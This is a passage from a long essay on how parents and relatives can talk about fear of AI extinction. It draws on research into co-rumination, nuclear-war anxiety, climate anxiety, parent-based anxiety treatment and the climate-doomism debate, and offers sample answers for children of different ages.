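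In 2010, the psychologists Erika Waller and Amanda Rose asked American students between about 10 and 17 how they and their mothers talked about problems. Students who co-ruminated more with their mothers described a better relationship. They also described more enmeshment (being so involved in each other's feelings that it is hard to keep the feelings separate) and reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression.

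An unhappy teenager has more problems to discuss, so the distress may cause the talking. But the combination of closeness and distress would make the habit hard for the family to notice. A mother and daughter who sit up late reading about AI may both feel, correctly, that they have never been so close. The daughter would have little reason to complain, and if she wanted to stop, she might feel that she was leaving her mother alone with the fear.

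When a teenager has a problem at school, such as falling out with her best friend, her mother can usually stay calm because it isn't happening to her. AI extinction threatens both of them. When the daughter says she is scared, her mother may answer that she is too. This is honest, and some teenagers would find it a relief, but it leaves neither of them in a good position to comfort the other.

### Growing up with the bomb

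Parents and psychologists argued about much of this in the 1980s, when people feared nuclear war. Since 1975, researchers at the University of Michigan have surveyed thousands of American high school seniors every year. According to Jerald Bachman, one of those researchers, the share who often worried about nuclear war roughly quadrupled between the mid-1970s and 1982, to about three in ten. Over the same period, the share who agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be the fate of all mankind within their lifetime rose from less than a quarter to about a third.

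Two psychiatrists, William Beardslee and John Mack, gave questionnaires to more than a thousand students of different ages for a task force of the American Psychiatric Association. They described many of the students as deeply troubled by the threat of nuclear war and doubtful that they had a future. Their work drew a lot of attention and criticism. The students weren't a representative sample, and a questionnaire about nuclear weapons is likely to make people sound worried about them.

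John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor avoided that problem by giving about 900 Californian teenagers a list of possible worries on which nuclear war was just one item. Nuclear war still ranked near the top, but the death of a parent ranked first. A child who asks about the end of the world may therefore be worried partly about losing a parent.

The dispute was about whether adults had caused the fear. In "Terrorizing Children", a 1985 Commentary article, Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn accused anti-nuclear teachers and psychologists of frightening children and then using that fear as an argument against nuclear weapons. Robert Coles, a child psychiatrist who had interviewed children from many backgrounds, found intense nuclear fear mainly among those with well-off parents who were active in the anti-nuclear movement. Poorer children had more immediate worries. Mack, by contrast, thought that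 children already knew about the bomb, and that adults who avoided the subject left them alone with it.

The students' fear in Bachman's figures is hard to blame on a small number of activists, because the Michigan survey covered the whole country and nuclear war was one topic among many. But adults in general may still have contributed. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, both superpowers were building new missiles, and by 1982 newspapers, teachers and parents were all talking about nuclear war more than they had in 1975. The students may have been reacting to the danger, to the talk about it or to both.

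Coles's and Bachman's observations could both be right. News might make all young people more worried, while their parents affect which of them worry most. AI extinction used to come up mainly in families like those of Coles's activists, but now any child with a phone can find it in the news.

After fear of nuclear war faded, children had other reasons to expect the end of the world. In a 2007 survey of 600 Australians aged 10 to 14, a quarter worried that the world would end before they got older. *Eco-anxiety in children* (Léger-Goodes, Malboeuf-Hurtubise and colleagues, 2022) cites this survey in a review of children's feelings about climate change. The review found only 18 publications on the subject, two of them newspaper articles. A child who expects AI to end the world may have expected it to end for another reason a few years earlier.

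### Young people and AI

Evidence about AI itself is even thinner. YouGov's polls on AI extinction covered only adults, so they can't show what a 12-year-old thinks.

Some young people describe their fear online. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. The posts date from 2023 to 2025, before the warnings of September 2026. The researchers used language models to help sort the posts by theme, and 146 were mainly about AI escaping control or threatening human existence.

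They summarise one of these, from a "younger user" who had become more and more anxious after reading and hearing about AI risk, including what experts said about the possibility of extinction. The post described panic about the future, a loss of meaning and fear for the user's family. In what may be the same post, a user was "genuinely terrified" by the idea of systems far better than humans, and panicked about dying young.

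No parent is a source of the fear in the summary. The young user got it from experts, apparently online, and worries about their parents. So even if a mother keeps her own fear to herself, her son may have come across the subject, and he may be keeping quiet to protect her.

Zhu and colleagues go further and say that for some users, particularly younger ones, hearing about speculative AI risks is enough to cause panic and hopelessness. Their data can't support that. Reddit users are anonymous, so the researchers generally didn't know their ages, and they acknowledge that they couldn't separate distress about AI from any other troubles users already had. People who heard the same experts and weren't upset wouldn't have posted about it.

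*Raised By a Doomer*, an essay published by the news site Tangle in November 2026, begins with a writer in London on a fine autumn day. Children are playing nearby, but the writer has just put away a phone and is trying to ease a "familiar tightness" in the throat. For six months, warnings about powerful AI have been filling the writer's social media feed. Some of the arguments seem strong, and the writer accepts that staying informed means feeling anxious and afraid.

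The title suggests the fear came from a parent, but in this opening scene it comes from the phone. Both could have contributed. Someone who grew up with a parent who expected disaster might find such warnings easier to believe, or harder to set aside, than a friend with the same feed. We can't tell from one person's story how much of the fear came from home, and the writer may not know either.

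## How can a parent answer a child who asks whether AI will kill everyone?

Shammas reports that Molly Kinder told CNN her "number one task" as a mother was to nurture her children and keep them alive. A parent who feels that way will badly want to promise a child that AI won't kill everyone. But a parent who thinks the risk is real can't honestly promise that, and telling the child everything might be worse.

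### Honesty and reassurance

A parent who answers "No, that's just a silly story" may get the child to sleep. But if the child later reads that Geoffrey Hinton takes the danger seriously, or overhears the same parent discussing it, the child may decide that the parent just says whatever is soothing, and stop asking.

There is a little experimental evidence that adults' lies affect children. In 2014 the psychologists Chelsea Hays and Leslie Carver had an adult tell some children that there was a big bowl of sweets in the next room, then admit there wasn't. School-age children who had heard the lie were more likely than those who hadn't to peek at a toy they weren't supposed to look at, and to lie about it afterwards. But a kind lie from a parent may not have the same effect as a stranger's lie about sweets.

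A young child who asks "Will AI kill everyone?" may be asking whether they are safe, not for a forecast, and a parent can honestly say that they are safe tonight. If the chance of extinction within the next decade is 10%, which is close to Evan Hubinger's estimate, and that risk is spread evenly, the chance on any one day is about 1 in 35,000.

The case for telling a child everything is stronger for teenagers, who are starting to make plans that depend on the future. A seven-year-old has no such plans and may take a 10% chance as a certainty. It may also help parents to consider whether they would be telling the child for the child's sake or their own. An adult who feels alone with the fear might feel better after sharing it, but the child then has to live with the fear too.

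A parent can be truthful without telling a child everything, as most parents already are about money or a grandparent's illness. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, a parent who thinks AI might kill a lot of people says the family tells its children "Not a lot" about such risks. One daughter became interested in extinction when she learned about the dinosaurs, and used to check the window for asteroids. The family has occasionally talked about AI, but the children can't really imagine anything worse than the pandemic. They seem more worried about pandas, because they hear about pandas outside the family. When their parents asked, the older children said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. This is one family's experience from before the warnings of September 2026, and children may hear much more about AI at school now.

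### What children understand at different ages

Between the ages of about five and seven, most children begin to understand that death is permanent and happens to everyone. But very young children respond more to the distress of the adults around them than to tragic events, according to Massachusetts General Hospital's Clay Center. So a six-year-old may remember that a parent looked frightened but forget what the parent said about AI.

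Slightly older children know more but often have odd gaps. Léger-Goodes and colleagues interviewed 15 Quebec children aged 8 to 10 about climate change. Five had never heard of it or couldn't explain it, and another thought the Earth was going to melt. The children were generally better at describing consequences, such as the danger to polar bears, than causes. A nine-year-old who asks about AI may be picturing a robot from a film, so it makes sense to find out what the child has heard before correcting or adding to it.

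At around 12, children become much better at thinking about hypothetical situations. ParentMap's *Ask Dr. Laura* (2026), a psychologist's advice column, explains that they can now imagine a future that hasn't happened and follow the "what ifs" wherever they lead. This helps them understand an argument about AI, but it also means they can lie awake thinking of further what ifs. The change is gradual, so some ten-year-olds will already think this way.

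This age may also be a good time to talk about AI more generally. PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (2026) suggests asking children how AI products are designed, why companies built them that way and how it feels to use them. A child who has thought about these questions will find it easier to understand why some engineers are worried, even though the questions aren't directly about extinction.

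### Accepting the fear

ParentMap's column answers a parent in the Seattle area who shares a 12-year-old daughter's worries about climate change, AI and the future. The psychologist remembers another mother, whose son was upset after learning at school that the oceans are warming. They spent an hour discussing and reading about it, and both ended up sad. The mother called it one of their best conversations ever, but also the start of their worst three months, because both were prone to anxiety and the talks became a habit. The psychologist blames co-rumination rather than the subject.

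The column mainly advises parents to "say both halves", by acknowledging that the thought is frightening and expressing confidence that the child can cope with it. The psychologist takes this idea from Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE), a treatment in which the therapist sees only the parents.

SPACE also asks parents to give up what its developers call accommodation, the things they do to spare a child anxiety, such as sleeping beside the child every night or giving constant reassurance. A reassured child feels better for a while, then asks again, and never finds out that the feeling would have passed without an answer. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a plan for a Dutch study, describes the usual course of 12 weekly hour-long sessions. Parents choose one habit to change, tell the child about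 it in a letter and then follow through.

Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, compared SPACE with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the standard talking treatment, in 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders. They randomly assigned 64 children to SPACE, in which the child never met the therapist, and 60 to CBT, in which the parents had no treatment. Ninety-seven children (78%) completed every session and assessment.

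Researchers found SPACE "non-inferior" to CBT, which means it may be slightly worse, but probably not by enough to matter. To test for this, researchers choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept in the new treatment, and check whether the results rule out anything worse. Suppose the margin was 15 percentage points and the new treatment's estimated cure rate was 2 points lower than the old one's. The new treatment would pass if the plausible range for the difference ran from 10 points worse to 6 points better, but it would fail if the range reached 20 points worse.

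About 60% of the children in both the SPACE and CBT groups no longer had any anxiety disorder after treatment, according to Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* (2020). The assessors didn't know which treatment each child had received. More children improved significantly with SPACE (87.5%) than with CBT (75.5%), but the trial was designed to rule out SPACE being much worse, so this doesn't show that it is better. The trial also had no untreated group, so some of these children might have recovered without treatment.

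This is good evidence for SPACE as a treatment for anxiety disorders, but weaker evidence for what a parent should say about AI. The children had problems such as separation anxiety and social phobia. A child can test those fears by facing the feared situation, but can't test a fear of extinction that way. Lebowitz and colleagues tested 12 sessions with a therapist as a whole, so the trial can't show how much one kind sentence contributed.

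Still, even a parent who is worried about AI can honestly say "I know you can cope with this," because it is a claim about the child rather than about AI. A sharp 12-year-old might object that nobody copes with extinction. The parent could agree, and explain that "this" means the worry.

### Stopping, and doing something

The column also recommends ending the conversation after about 20 minutes of real talk and then doing something physical, such as taking a walk or dealing with the compost. The 20 minutes seem to be the psychologist's own estimate. *I want to talk about climate change*, a study of an arts and philosophy programme in elementary schools, offers some support for the general idea. It cites the researcher Pihkala, who thinks that people adapting to climate change need action, grief and distance from the subject, so children should sometimes be able to avoid news about it. This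 is a theory, not a test of whether shorter talks leave children calmer.

There is more research on the column's next suggestion, a small action, but it is less encouraging. Ojala (2012), in *How do children cope with global climate change?*, surveyed 293 Swedish 12-year-olds and found three main ways of coping. Some children played the problem down. Some used problem-focused coping, such as looking up what a child could do to help. Others used meaning-focused coping, in which they took the threat seriously but also found reasons for hope, such as trust in scientists or the fact that more people now care.

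Children who used more problem-focused coping believed more strongly that something can be done about a threat and that they can help to do it (a correlation of 0.51). They also felt slightly more anxious and depressed in general (0.19), but this link almost disappeared (0.03) when Ojala adjusted for how much they worried about the climate. One survey can't show whether looking for solutions made children worry more or worrying made them look harder for solutions.

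Meaning-focused coping seemed to protect them. Problem-focused coping predicted bad feelings fairly strongly among children who used little meaning-focused coping (a coefficient of 0.44), but among those who used a lot, the link was weak and may have been chance (0.10). *Meaning making and fostering radical hope* cautions that researchers have yet to validate Ojala's model with varied groups of children, and that acting on a problem can give a child too much sense of personal responsibility for it. The University of Helsinki's recent *Broadest study to date on climate change distress among Finnish adolescents* similarly reports that environmentally friendly behaviour alone can increase young people's distress, because nobody can solve climate change individually.

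A parent who suggests an action should make it clear that the child isn't responsible for the result. A 12-year-old could write to a politician about AI, as long as she knows that adults are meant to do most of the work. It should also be her choice. When Léger-Goodes and colleagues asked one Quebec child why he picked up litter and composted, he said it wasn't really him who chose to do it. A walk or a board game may be better for a child who just needs to stop thinking about AI.

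Reasons for hope are harder to find for AI than for the climate. Children in Ojala's survey could trust scientists to find a solution, but some of the scientists who know most about AI are warning that it is dangerous. A parent can truthfully say that many people are working on safety, that politicians have started to pay attention and that plenty of experts think the danger is small. Ojala warns teachers against encouraging naïve trust or unrealistic optimism, and the warning also applies to parents talking about AI.

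Playing the problem down was also linked to slightly fewer bad feelings in her study (−0.16), but children who did it felt less able to make a difference and did less for the environment. Ojala considers this a serious drawback, though a parent may care more about a child's peace of mind than about whether the child becomes an activist. The view that the danger from AI is exaggerated is also a respectable one, held by Yann LeCun among others, so a child who reaches it isn't necessarily avoiding the truth.

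### How parents talk

Ojala and Bengtsson (2019), in *Young People's Coping Strategies Concerning Climate Change*, asked 705 older teenagers how their parents and friends talked about problems in society. They found two patterns, one supportive and focused on solutions and one combining dismissal with doom and gloom. Teenagers who reported more of the supportive pattern used more problem-focused and meaning-focused coping, while those who reported more of the dismissive and gloomy pattern tended to play down climate change.

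Dismissal and gloom belong to the same pattern because in both the parent doesn't respond to the teenager's feelings. A father can do both at once by saying that the planet is finished and there is no point in getting upset about it. Ojala also writes, in *When Young People Worry About Climate Change*, that young people who play down climate change think their parents and teachers don't take their feelings about such problems seriously.

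These studies relied on teenagers' own accounts of their parents, and gloomy teenagers may be more likely to remember gloomy conversations. Spitzer et al. (2023) point out in *Supporting youth emotionally when communicating about climate change* that only a few correlational studies have examined how to respond to adolescents' feelings on the subject. The Quebec interviews are consistent with these findings but covered very few families. Children whose parents knew they were worried often had several ways of coping, including talking to those parents, while children whose parents hadn't noticed tended to mention only one. An 11-year-old said it was a relief to talk to someone close and be told "that yes it's horrible".

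ParentMap's last piece of advice, that parents watch their own alarm, has the best experimental support, because children learn fear from what their parents say and how their parents look. A parent doesn't have to pretend to feel nothing. Someone who has just read something frightening can say "That's a big question, let me think and we'll talk after dinner", and then keep the promise. It also helps not to leave the news on in the background. *Helping Youth Cope with Media Coverage of Disasters*, a fact sheet for parents by Houston, Rosenholtz and Weisbrod, recommends limiting how much news children watch, answering their questions honestly and keeping to normal routines.

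### Three possible answers

The following answers are invented illustrations, and nobody has tested them. They are for a parent who thinks that AI extinction is a real possibility but that survival is more likely. The first is for a child of six:

> "Did you hear about that somewhere? Some grown-ups do worry about it, and lots of them are working to keep computers safe. That's a job for grown-ups. You're safe tonight, and I'm here."

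The opening question lets the child mention the film or older cousin that prompted the fear. The rest is true, but it leaves out probabilities and expert opinions, which a six-year-old can't use. The parent promises safety only for tonight because they can't promise more. Their tone of voice probably matters more than the words.

A 12-year-old might hear this:

> "I don't think it will, but I can't promise. Some people who know a lot about AI are really worried, and others think they're wrong. It's horrible not knowing, but I think you can cope with it. What have you read? Tell me if you hear something new, too."

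A 12-year-old can understand that experts disagree and will probably look it up anyway, so hiding the disagreement would risk the parent's credibility. The answer includes no number because even adults misunderstand p(doom). The sentence about not knowing includes both halves of ParentMap's advice. "Tell me if you hear something new" keeps the subject open without inviting the same question every night. If the child does ask every night, the parent can kindly say that the answer hasn't changed.

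The answer for a 16-year-old is franker:

> "I think it could happen, and it scares me sometimes. I also think we'll probably be all right, and I could be wrong about all of it. I'll send you the best argument I know on each side, and you can tell me what you think. Keep making plans. If you want to do something about it, I'll help, but it isn't your job to fix it or to cheer me up."

A teenager this age would probably notice if the parent were hiding a strong fear, so the parent admits it but tells the teenager they don't have to provide comfort. Sending arguments from both sides lets the teenager disagree. The parent says "Keep making plans" because a 16-year-old might otherwise decide that exams no longer matter, when even by the parent's own estimate they probably will matter.

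A parent who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not couldn't honestly say "I don't think it will" or "we'll probably be all right". They could say "I'm more worried than most people, and I hope I'm wrong", which would be true and still leave the child some room for hope.

### When the parents disagree

One parent may be frightened while the other thinks the subject is nonsense. Ojala and Bengtsson found that communication with fathers was particularly important in explaining whether teenagers played down climate change or looked for solutions. It isn't clear why, or whether the same is true of AI, but a worried mother probably shouldn't assume that only her conversations matter.

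Parents who disagree about AI can still respond to a child's feelings in the same way. A sceptical father can say "I think it's very unlikely, but I can see it's frightening you", which states his doubt while acknowledging the child's fear. With a six-year-old, the parents could agree beforehand on a couple of sentences they both believe, such as "You're safe tonight" and "Adults are working on it".

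Parents who disagree about the risk can tell an older child so: "Mum's more worried about this than I am, and there are clever people on both sides." This is honest, and it shows the child that two people can disagree about something frightening and still get along. The conversation goes wrong if either parent tries to win the child over. If a mother tells her son that his father just doesn't understand, or asks him to keep their talks secret, he has to choose between his parents as well as worry about AI.

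### When a child needs professional help

Worry alone isn't a sign of illness. *Climate change-related worry among Australian adolescents* (Sciberras and Fernando, 2022), an eight-year study, found that climate worry can go with involvement in society but also with greater depression. Léger-Goodes and colleagues describe mild climate anxiety as a normal response to a stressful reality and distinguish it from distress that limits daily activities. They mention panic attacks, insomnia and obsessive thinking among people who feel overwhelmed.

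A child who is afraid of AI may need help if for several weeks they have slept badly, avoided school or friends, lost interest in things they used to enjoy, or asked for reassurance many times a day without being able to stop. A child who talks about wanting to die or about self-harm needs help the same day.

Parents don't have to settle whether AI is dangerous before they call a doctor or therapist, because a child who can't sleep needs help either way. If the child refuses to go, SPACE may still be possible, since only the parents attend. *Tele-SPACE* describes a version that therapists gave to groups of mothers by video. Anxiety fell among the 50 mothers studied and among their children. The study had no comparison group, so the treatment may not have been the reason, but a frightened parent might also welcome the help.

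## What does the dispute over climate doomism show?

A parent can only tell a child "we'll probably be all right" if the parent believes it. In the dispute over climate doomism, some people who were worried about climate change said publicly that they no longer believed this, and others who were just as worried told them they were doing harm. Researchers have since tested parts of the argument.

### Two writers who thought it was too late

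Jem Bendell, a professor at the University of Cumbria who taught businesses about sustainability, is not a climate scientist. For his paper *Deep Adaptation* (2018), he reviewed the science for the first time since 1994 and concluded that societies would soon collapse. He asks readers to picture this in their own lives, with no power, no tap water and the fear of a violent death before they starve. Journal reviewers wanted major changes, and one asked him not to dishearten readers. He released the paper through his own institute instead, and people downloaded it more than half a million times in the following year.

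Governments usually adapt to climate change with measures like flood defences, so that life can go on much as before. Bendell wanted people to prepare for that life to end by asking what they most want to keep, what they must give up, which older ways of living they could bring back, and with whom they should make peace. In the revised edition of 2020, he says he has "chosen to interpret the information as indicating inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction", but also that the paper doesn't prove collapse is inevitable.

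The novelist Jonathan Franzen reached a similar conclusion by thinking about politics. In *What If We Stopped Pretending?*, a New Yorker essay, Franzen (2019) listed what it would take to keep warming below two degrees. Every major polluting country would have to rebuild its economy and spend vast sums without wasting them, and huge numbers of people would have to accept higher taxes and a less comfortable life. He couldn't imagine any future in which all this happened.

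He still wanted to cut emissions, because even half measures would make the near future less severe. But he thought that money spent on an unlikely attempt at prevention would be unavailable for dealing with fires, floods and refugees. He also counted fair elections and a free press as climate action, since a hotter world will need strong institutions. His example of hope was a small farm in Santa Cruz that gives work to homeless people.

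KQED's *Jonathan Franzen says its too late for us on climate change* reports that climate scientists were among those who quickly attacked Franzen's essay. One weakness is that Franzen treats two degrees of warming as a point of no return, beyond which the size of the overshoot probably makes no difference in the long run. Most climate scientists expect the damage to grow with every fraction of a degree, so it is always worth preventing more warming. But some researchers sympathised with him. Schmitz (2019), in *Giving up false hope*, argues that Franzen's fatalism is uncomfortable but may inspire people more than unrealistic optimism does.

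### Mann's charge

The climate scientist Michael Mann objects to doomism because he thinks the science doesn't support it and it may lead to inaction. Harvard Gazette's *Forget ‘doomers.’ Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024) describes his response to people who believe that the Arctic and the oceans have already released enough methane to make extinction unavoidable. He says this fits neither current measurements nor what scientists know about an ancient mass extinction.

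Mann's second objection is that the people most likely to despair are those who care most, so the movement loses its best campaigners. His interviewer in *Urgency and Agency* (Barnett), a behavioural scientist who works on sustainability, admits to sometimes being a climate doomist and says they felt more optimistic after reading his book. Mann thinks people need to hear both that the danger is urgent and that they can do something about it.

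Mann also says that polluters and oil-producing states encourage doomism because it keeps campaigners quiet. The evidence for that claim is weaker. In Scientific American's *Climate Deniers Shift Tactics to ‘Inactivism’*, he notes that conservative media give airtime to Guy McPherson, who thinks life on Earth has about ten years left, but says he has no evidence that fossil fuel companies fund people like McPherson. Hulme (2021), in *The Manichean Mann*, thinks Mann is half right but complains that Mann's book is full of wars, battles and enemies. Mann does tell Barnett that people in despair are good-hearted victims and not the enemy, but a son who has lost hope probably won't feel better if he hears that he is helping the oil companies.

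Mann objects that the evidence is against doomism and that doomism is discouraging. The first objection, if correct, is a reason to stop believing it, but a discouraging belief can still be true. Bendell similarly says it is odd to censor our own conclusions because of how they might come across to others. He thinks the experts who worry about this are condescending to the public and had no good evidence about how bleak messages affect people.

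He also thinks despair can be useful. People who are bereaved or terminally ill sometimes come through it with a new sense of what matters. He reports that when he asked his mature students to consider collapse as inevitable, they became more creative and less concerned with conforming, rather than apathetic or depressed.

That is a teacher's impression of his own students, who got to know each other and spent time in nature before they looked at the bad news. Someone who gets a link to the paper from a worried sister has had no such preparation. Some of Bendell's other observations support Mann. The idea of extinction within a few years leads him to focus on truth, love and joy, but it can also make him lose interest in planning for the future. And in Facebook groups for people who think extinction is near, he has seen members call doubters weak and deluded.

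Part of the disagreement is about what counts as action. If a woman stops campaigning against coal and starts a community farm, Mann's cause has lost a campaigner, but Franzen would say she is doing what the situation calls for.

Optimism also carries a risk. Mann said in 2024 that the world could still keep warming below 1.5 degrees, which now looks very unlikely. Franzen had asked what people whose hope depends on an optimistic scenario will do once it becomes impossible. Some may give up then, because they were told for years that this was the target that mattered.

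### What a bleak message did

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of motivating people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of the 11 or to a comparison group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One of the 11 was a frightening illustrated text that told readers they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

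That wording closely follows a 2017 New York Magazine article by David Wallace-Wells about how bad warming could get. Mann had criticised the article for feeding a sense of doom, and Bendell had defended it, so the researchers tested something very close to what the two men disagreed about.

The bleak text made people 12.1% more willing to share a climate message on social media (plausible range 9.8 to 14.6%), the largest gain from any of the 11. Even people who mostly doubted climate change became more willing. But the text also seemed to make people do less in the next task, which took more effort. They could search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page they finished, up to eight. People who had read the bleak text finished fewer pages than those who had read Dickens.

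One reason the results could differ is that sharing only required participants to say they were willing to post a tip about eating less meat and dairy, whereas the number task was tedious. Another is that the methods that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people who had signed up for a 15-minute survey may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the 11 methods increased tree planting. The bleak text was not one of them, so lack of time may not be the whole explanation.

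Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that planting a few trees may seem futile to someone who has just read about such an enormous threat. This is Mann's theory on a small scale, but they didn't test it. One reason to doubt it is that two interventions that took a while but weren't gloomy also reduced tree planting. One was an appeal to work together, and the other was writing a letter to a future adult about one's efforts to protect the planet.

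A third possibility is that people who had agreed to share the tip felt they had done their part. In every group, though, those willing to share planted more trees than those who weren't. That doesn't rule out this explanation, since people who care about the climate would tend to do both.

The bleak text also reduced support for climate policies among people who didn't already believe strongly in climate change. If fear of AI works similarly, a frightening message would work worst on the sceptical relative the speaker most wants to persuade.

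None of this fully tests Mann's charge, because the text described how terrible things could become but did not say that it was too late. Mann himself thinks people should be alarmed. To test his charge, researchers would need to compare readers who are told that a terrible danger is preventable with readers who are told that it is certain.

### Worry without hopelessness

Some newer studies of young people measure worry and hopelessness separately. In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, 91% of participants said they were worried about the effects of climate change, but "hopeless" was among the feelings they reported least, with an average score of 1.34, compared with 1.81 for "worried" and 2.22 for "concerned". "Powerless" scored 1.73, and 71.5% didn't believe their own actions were making a difference. People can feel powerless and still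 have hope if they think others might solve the problem.

Worry doesn't always disrupt people's lives. *Climate change distress running high among US youth across the political spectrum* reports a 2024 survey in which 57.9% were very or extremely worried about climate change, while 38.3% said their feelings about it harmed their daily life. So at least 19% of the sample must have been very or extremely worried without reporting this harm.

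*Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, a trial of a short video, cites research in its introduction showing that anxiety can sometimes paralyse people but often goes with taking action. In that research, anxiety seems most useful when people also have hope and ways of coping. In *‘There’s no helpline’*, a study of mental health services for young people, some of the professionals interviewed thought a certain amount of climate worry was healthy. They linked hopelessness to distrust of governments and to not feeling heard. That is their opinion, but it suggests that hopelessness may depend on how other people respond as well as on the size of the threat.

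### Feeling ignored or dismissed

The best-known figures on how people respond come from Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021), in *Climate anxiety in children and young people*. They surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries, without revealing the topic beforehand. About 19% said they didn't talk to other people about climate change. Of those who did, 48% said others had ignored or dismissed them.

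Among young people who talked about climate change, about 65% in India had felt ignored or dismissed, compared with 31% in France. In the United States, 30% didn't talk about it at all, the highest share of any country surveyed. The survey can't explain these differences. Young Americans may not talk about it because they expect a bad reaction, or just because the subject doesn't come up.

The question behind the 48% was about "other people", who could be parents, classmates or strangers online, so the figure doesn't measure how parents behave. One bad conversation was enough for a yes, and some respondents may have felt dismissed by someone who listened carefully and then disagreed. Still, feeling dismissed is common, and it probably hurts more when the other person is someone you live with.

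In the same survey, 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". Respondents could only answer yes, no or prefer not to say, so the figure doesn't distinguish people who are sure of catastrophe from those who are angry and fairly pessimistic. Similarly, a parent who hears a teenager say "we're doomed" can't tell from those words alone which the teenager means.

Interviews give a better idea of what a listener might hear. *Understanding youths' concerns about climate change*, a study of young people in France and the United States, found anger and frustration at older people's apathy. A seven-year-old American was "disappointed in all the humans that are doing this". A 16-year-old remembered dreading in middle school that she would die within a few years if she didn't go vegan. A father who drives to work and eats beef could easily think either remark was about him, and defend himself when his daughter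 wanted comfort.

Studies of whether parents' climate worry spreads to their children have had mixed results. Pinho (2025), in *The role of parental identity in experiencing climate change anxiety*, surveyed 2,055 Portuguese parents about their own climate anxiety. The parents divided 100% among identities such as parent, friend and worker by importance, and those who gave a larger share to being a parent were slightly less anxious about the climate (a correlation of −0.13).

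This is surprising, given that Molly Kinder said she reacted to the AI warnings as a mother. But the correlation accounts for less than 2% of the differences in anxiety. And the questionnaire measured lasting problems such as losing sleep, not a moment of terror on the way home from school. Perhaps parents absorbed in their children have less time to dwell on the climate.

For couples, the most relevant figure in Hickman and colleagues' survey may be that climate change made 39% of the young people hesitant to have children, while 57% said it didn't. If they paired up at random, about 45% of couples would have one partner from each group. The real share is presumably lower, because people tend to choose partners who think as they do, but it could still be large. The survey covered individuals, so it doesn't show what happens when one partner is unsure about having children and the other has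 always wanted a baby.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Climate change and AI extinction are both enormous threats that one person can do very little about. Someone frightened of either may want comfort but get an argument or be told not to worry. Being brushed off by a brother probably feels much the same whatever the subject. The listener may also feel accused, though with AI this applies mainly to relatives who work in the industry or are keen users.

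Experts agree less about AI extinction than about climate change. One message Vlasceanu and colleagues tested said that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming, mainly because of human activity. Nobody could honestly write a similar sentence about AI extinction. But the climate scientists' agreement doesn't extend to Bendell's claim that collapse is inevitable, so Mann can tell a climate doomist that the science is against them. A man with a p(doom) of 10% can't be dismissed like that, because plenty of experts share his view. If he were certain that everyone will die, he would be nearly as far from most AI experts as Bendell is from most climate scientists.

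People who fear AI also give a number for total extinction much more often than climate scientists, who rarely do. When scientists do give a figure, it can change as others repeat it. Bendell, a professor, writes that two reputable scientists, Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan, calculated a 20% chance of human extinction this century. Their 2017 paper gave a one-in-20 chance that warming would become catastrophic by 2050 if emissions went unchecked, and mentioned threats to human existence only for even greater warming. Someone worried about AI can easily make a similar mistake when talking with family.

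Climate change has also done damage that people can see. Among the richer countries in Hickman's survey, worry was highest in Portugal, which had suffered severe wildfires. A sceptical mother can look at a burnt hillside and accept that something is wrong, even if she thinks her son exaggerates what comes next. AI has caused harm too, but none of it resembles human extinction on a smaller scale.

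Franzen expects climate disaster to be messy, with one crisis after another, whereas a nuclear war or an asteroid strike would end the world suddenly. Many people picture AI extinction as sudden too, which makes it harder to find something useful to do once they are sure it is coming. A climate doomist can still plant a garden, get to know the neighbours or make the house safer from floods. Bendell's question about what we most want to keep has no answer if nobody survives. So AI doomism could discourage people even more than climate doomism, although no experiment has compared them. But Franzen also argues that a good thing done today is good today, whatever happens later, and that still applies to AI.

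Finally, families know what they are supposed to do about the climate, such as flying less, eating less meat or insulating the loft. These habits give parents and children something to do together, but also something to fight about. Mann thinks that quarrels over who is vegan and who flies mostly divide people who are on the same side. Such quarrels may not change much either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* describes experiments in which telling people the size of their carbon footprint failed to change their behaviour. Families who fear AI have no such list of things to do. A daughter can ask her father to stop using a chatbot, but neither is likely to believe that this will save anybody.

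## Should one raise the fear with adult relatives, and how?

A daughter who can't suggest anything useful for her father to do about AI may wonder what telling him about her fear would achieve.

Someone very worried about AI once asked an online forum whether it was wrong to talk to people about doom, and whether it would be better to lie and claim to be only mildly concerned. One person replied by asking why it mattered what ordinary people thought. Warning everybody about AIDS or polluted groundwater makes sense, this person argued, because each person can avoid unsafe sex or stop tipping motor oil in the yard. But they saw AI as more like nuclear war, which a few people work on full time, and couldn't see how telling a mother-in-law that the world was doomed would help.

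The worried person gave several reasons for talking about the fear. People deserve a say in their future, or at least some idea of what is coming. Artists can describe a good future as well as engineers can. Politicians pay more attention to a danger when voters do. The worried person also felt depressed and alone when nobody understood what they were talking about. Most of these are reasons to inform the public, and a mother-in-law has only one vote among millions. Loneliness is a better reason to talk to family in particular.

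### Reasons to speak and reasons not to

Telling relatives about a fear is different from trying to convince them that the danger is real. Someone who says "I've been frightened about AI, and it's affecting my plans" is telling the truth whatever AI turns out to do. A mother who has been wondering why her son is so quiet may be glad to hear it, and she can understand it without deciding whether the danger is real.

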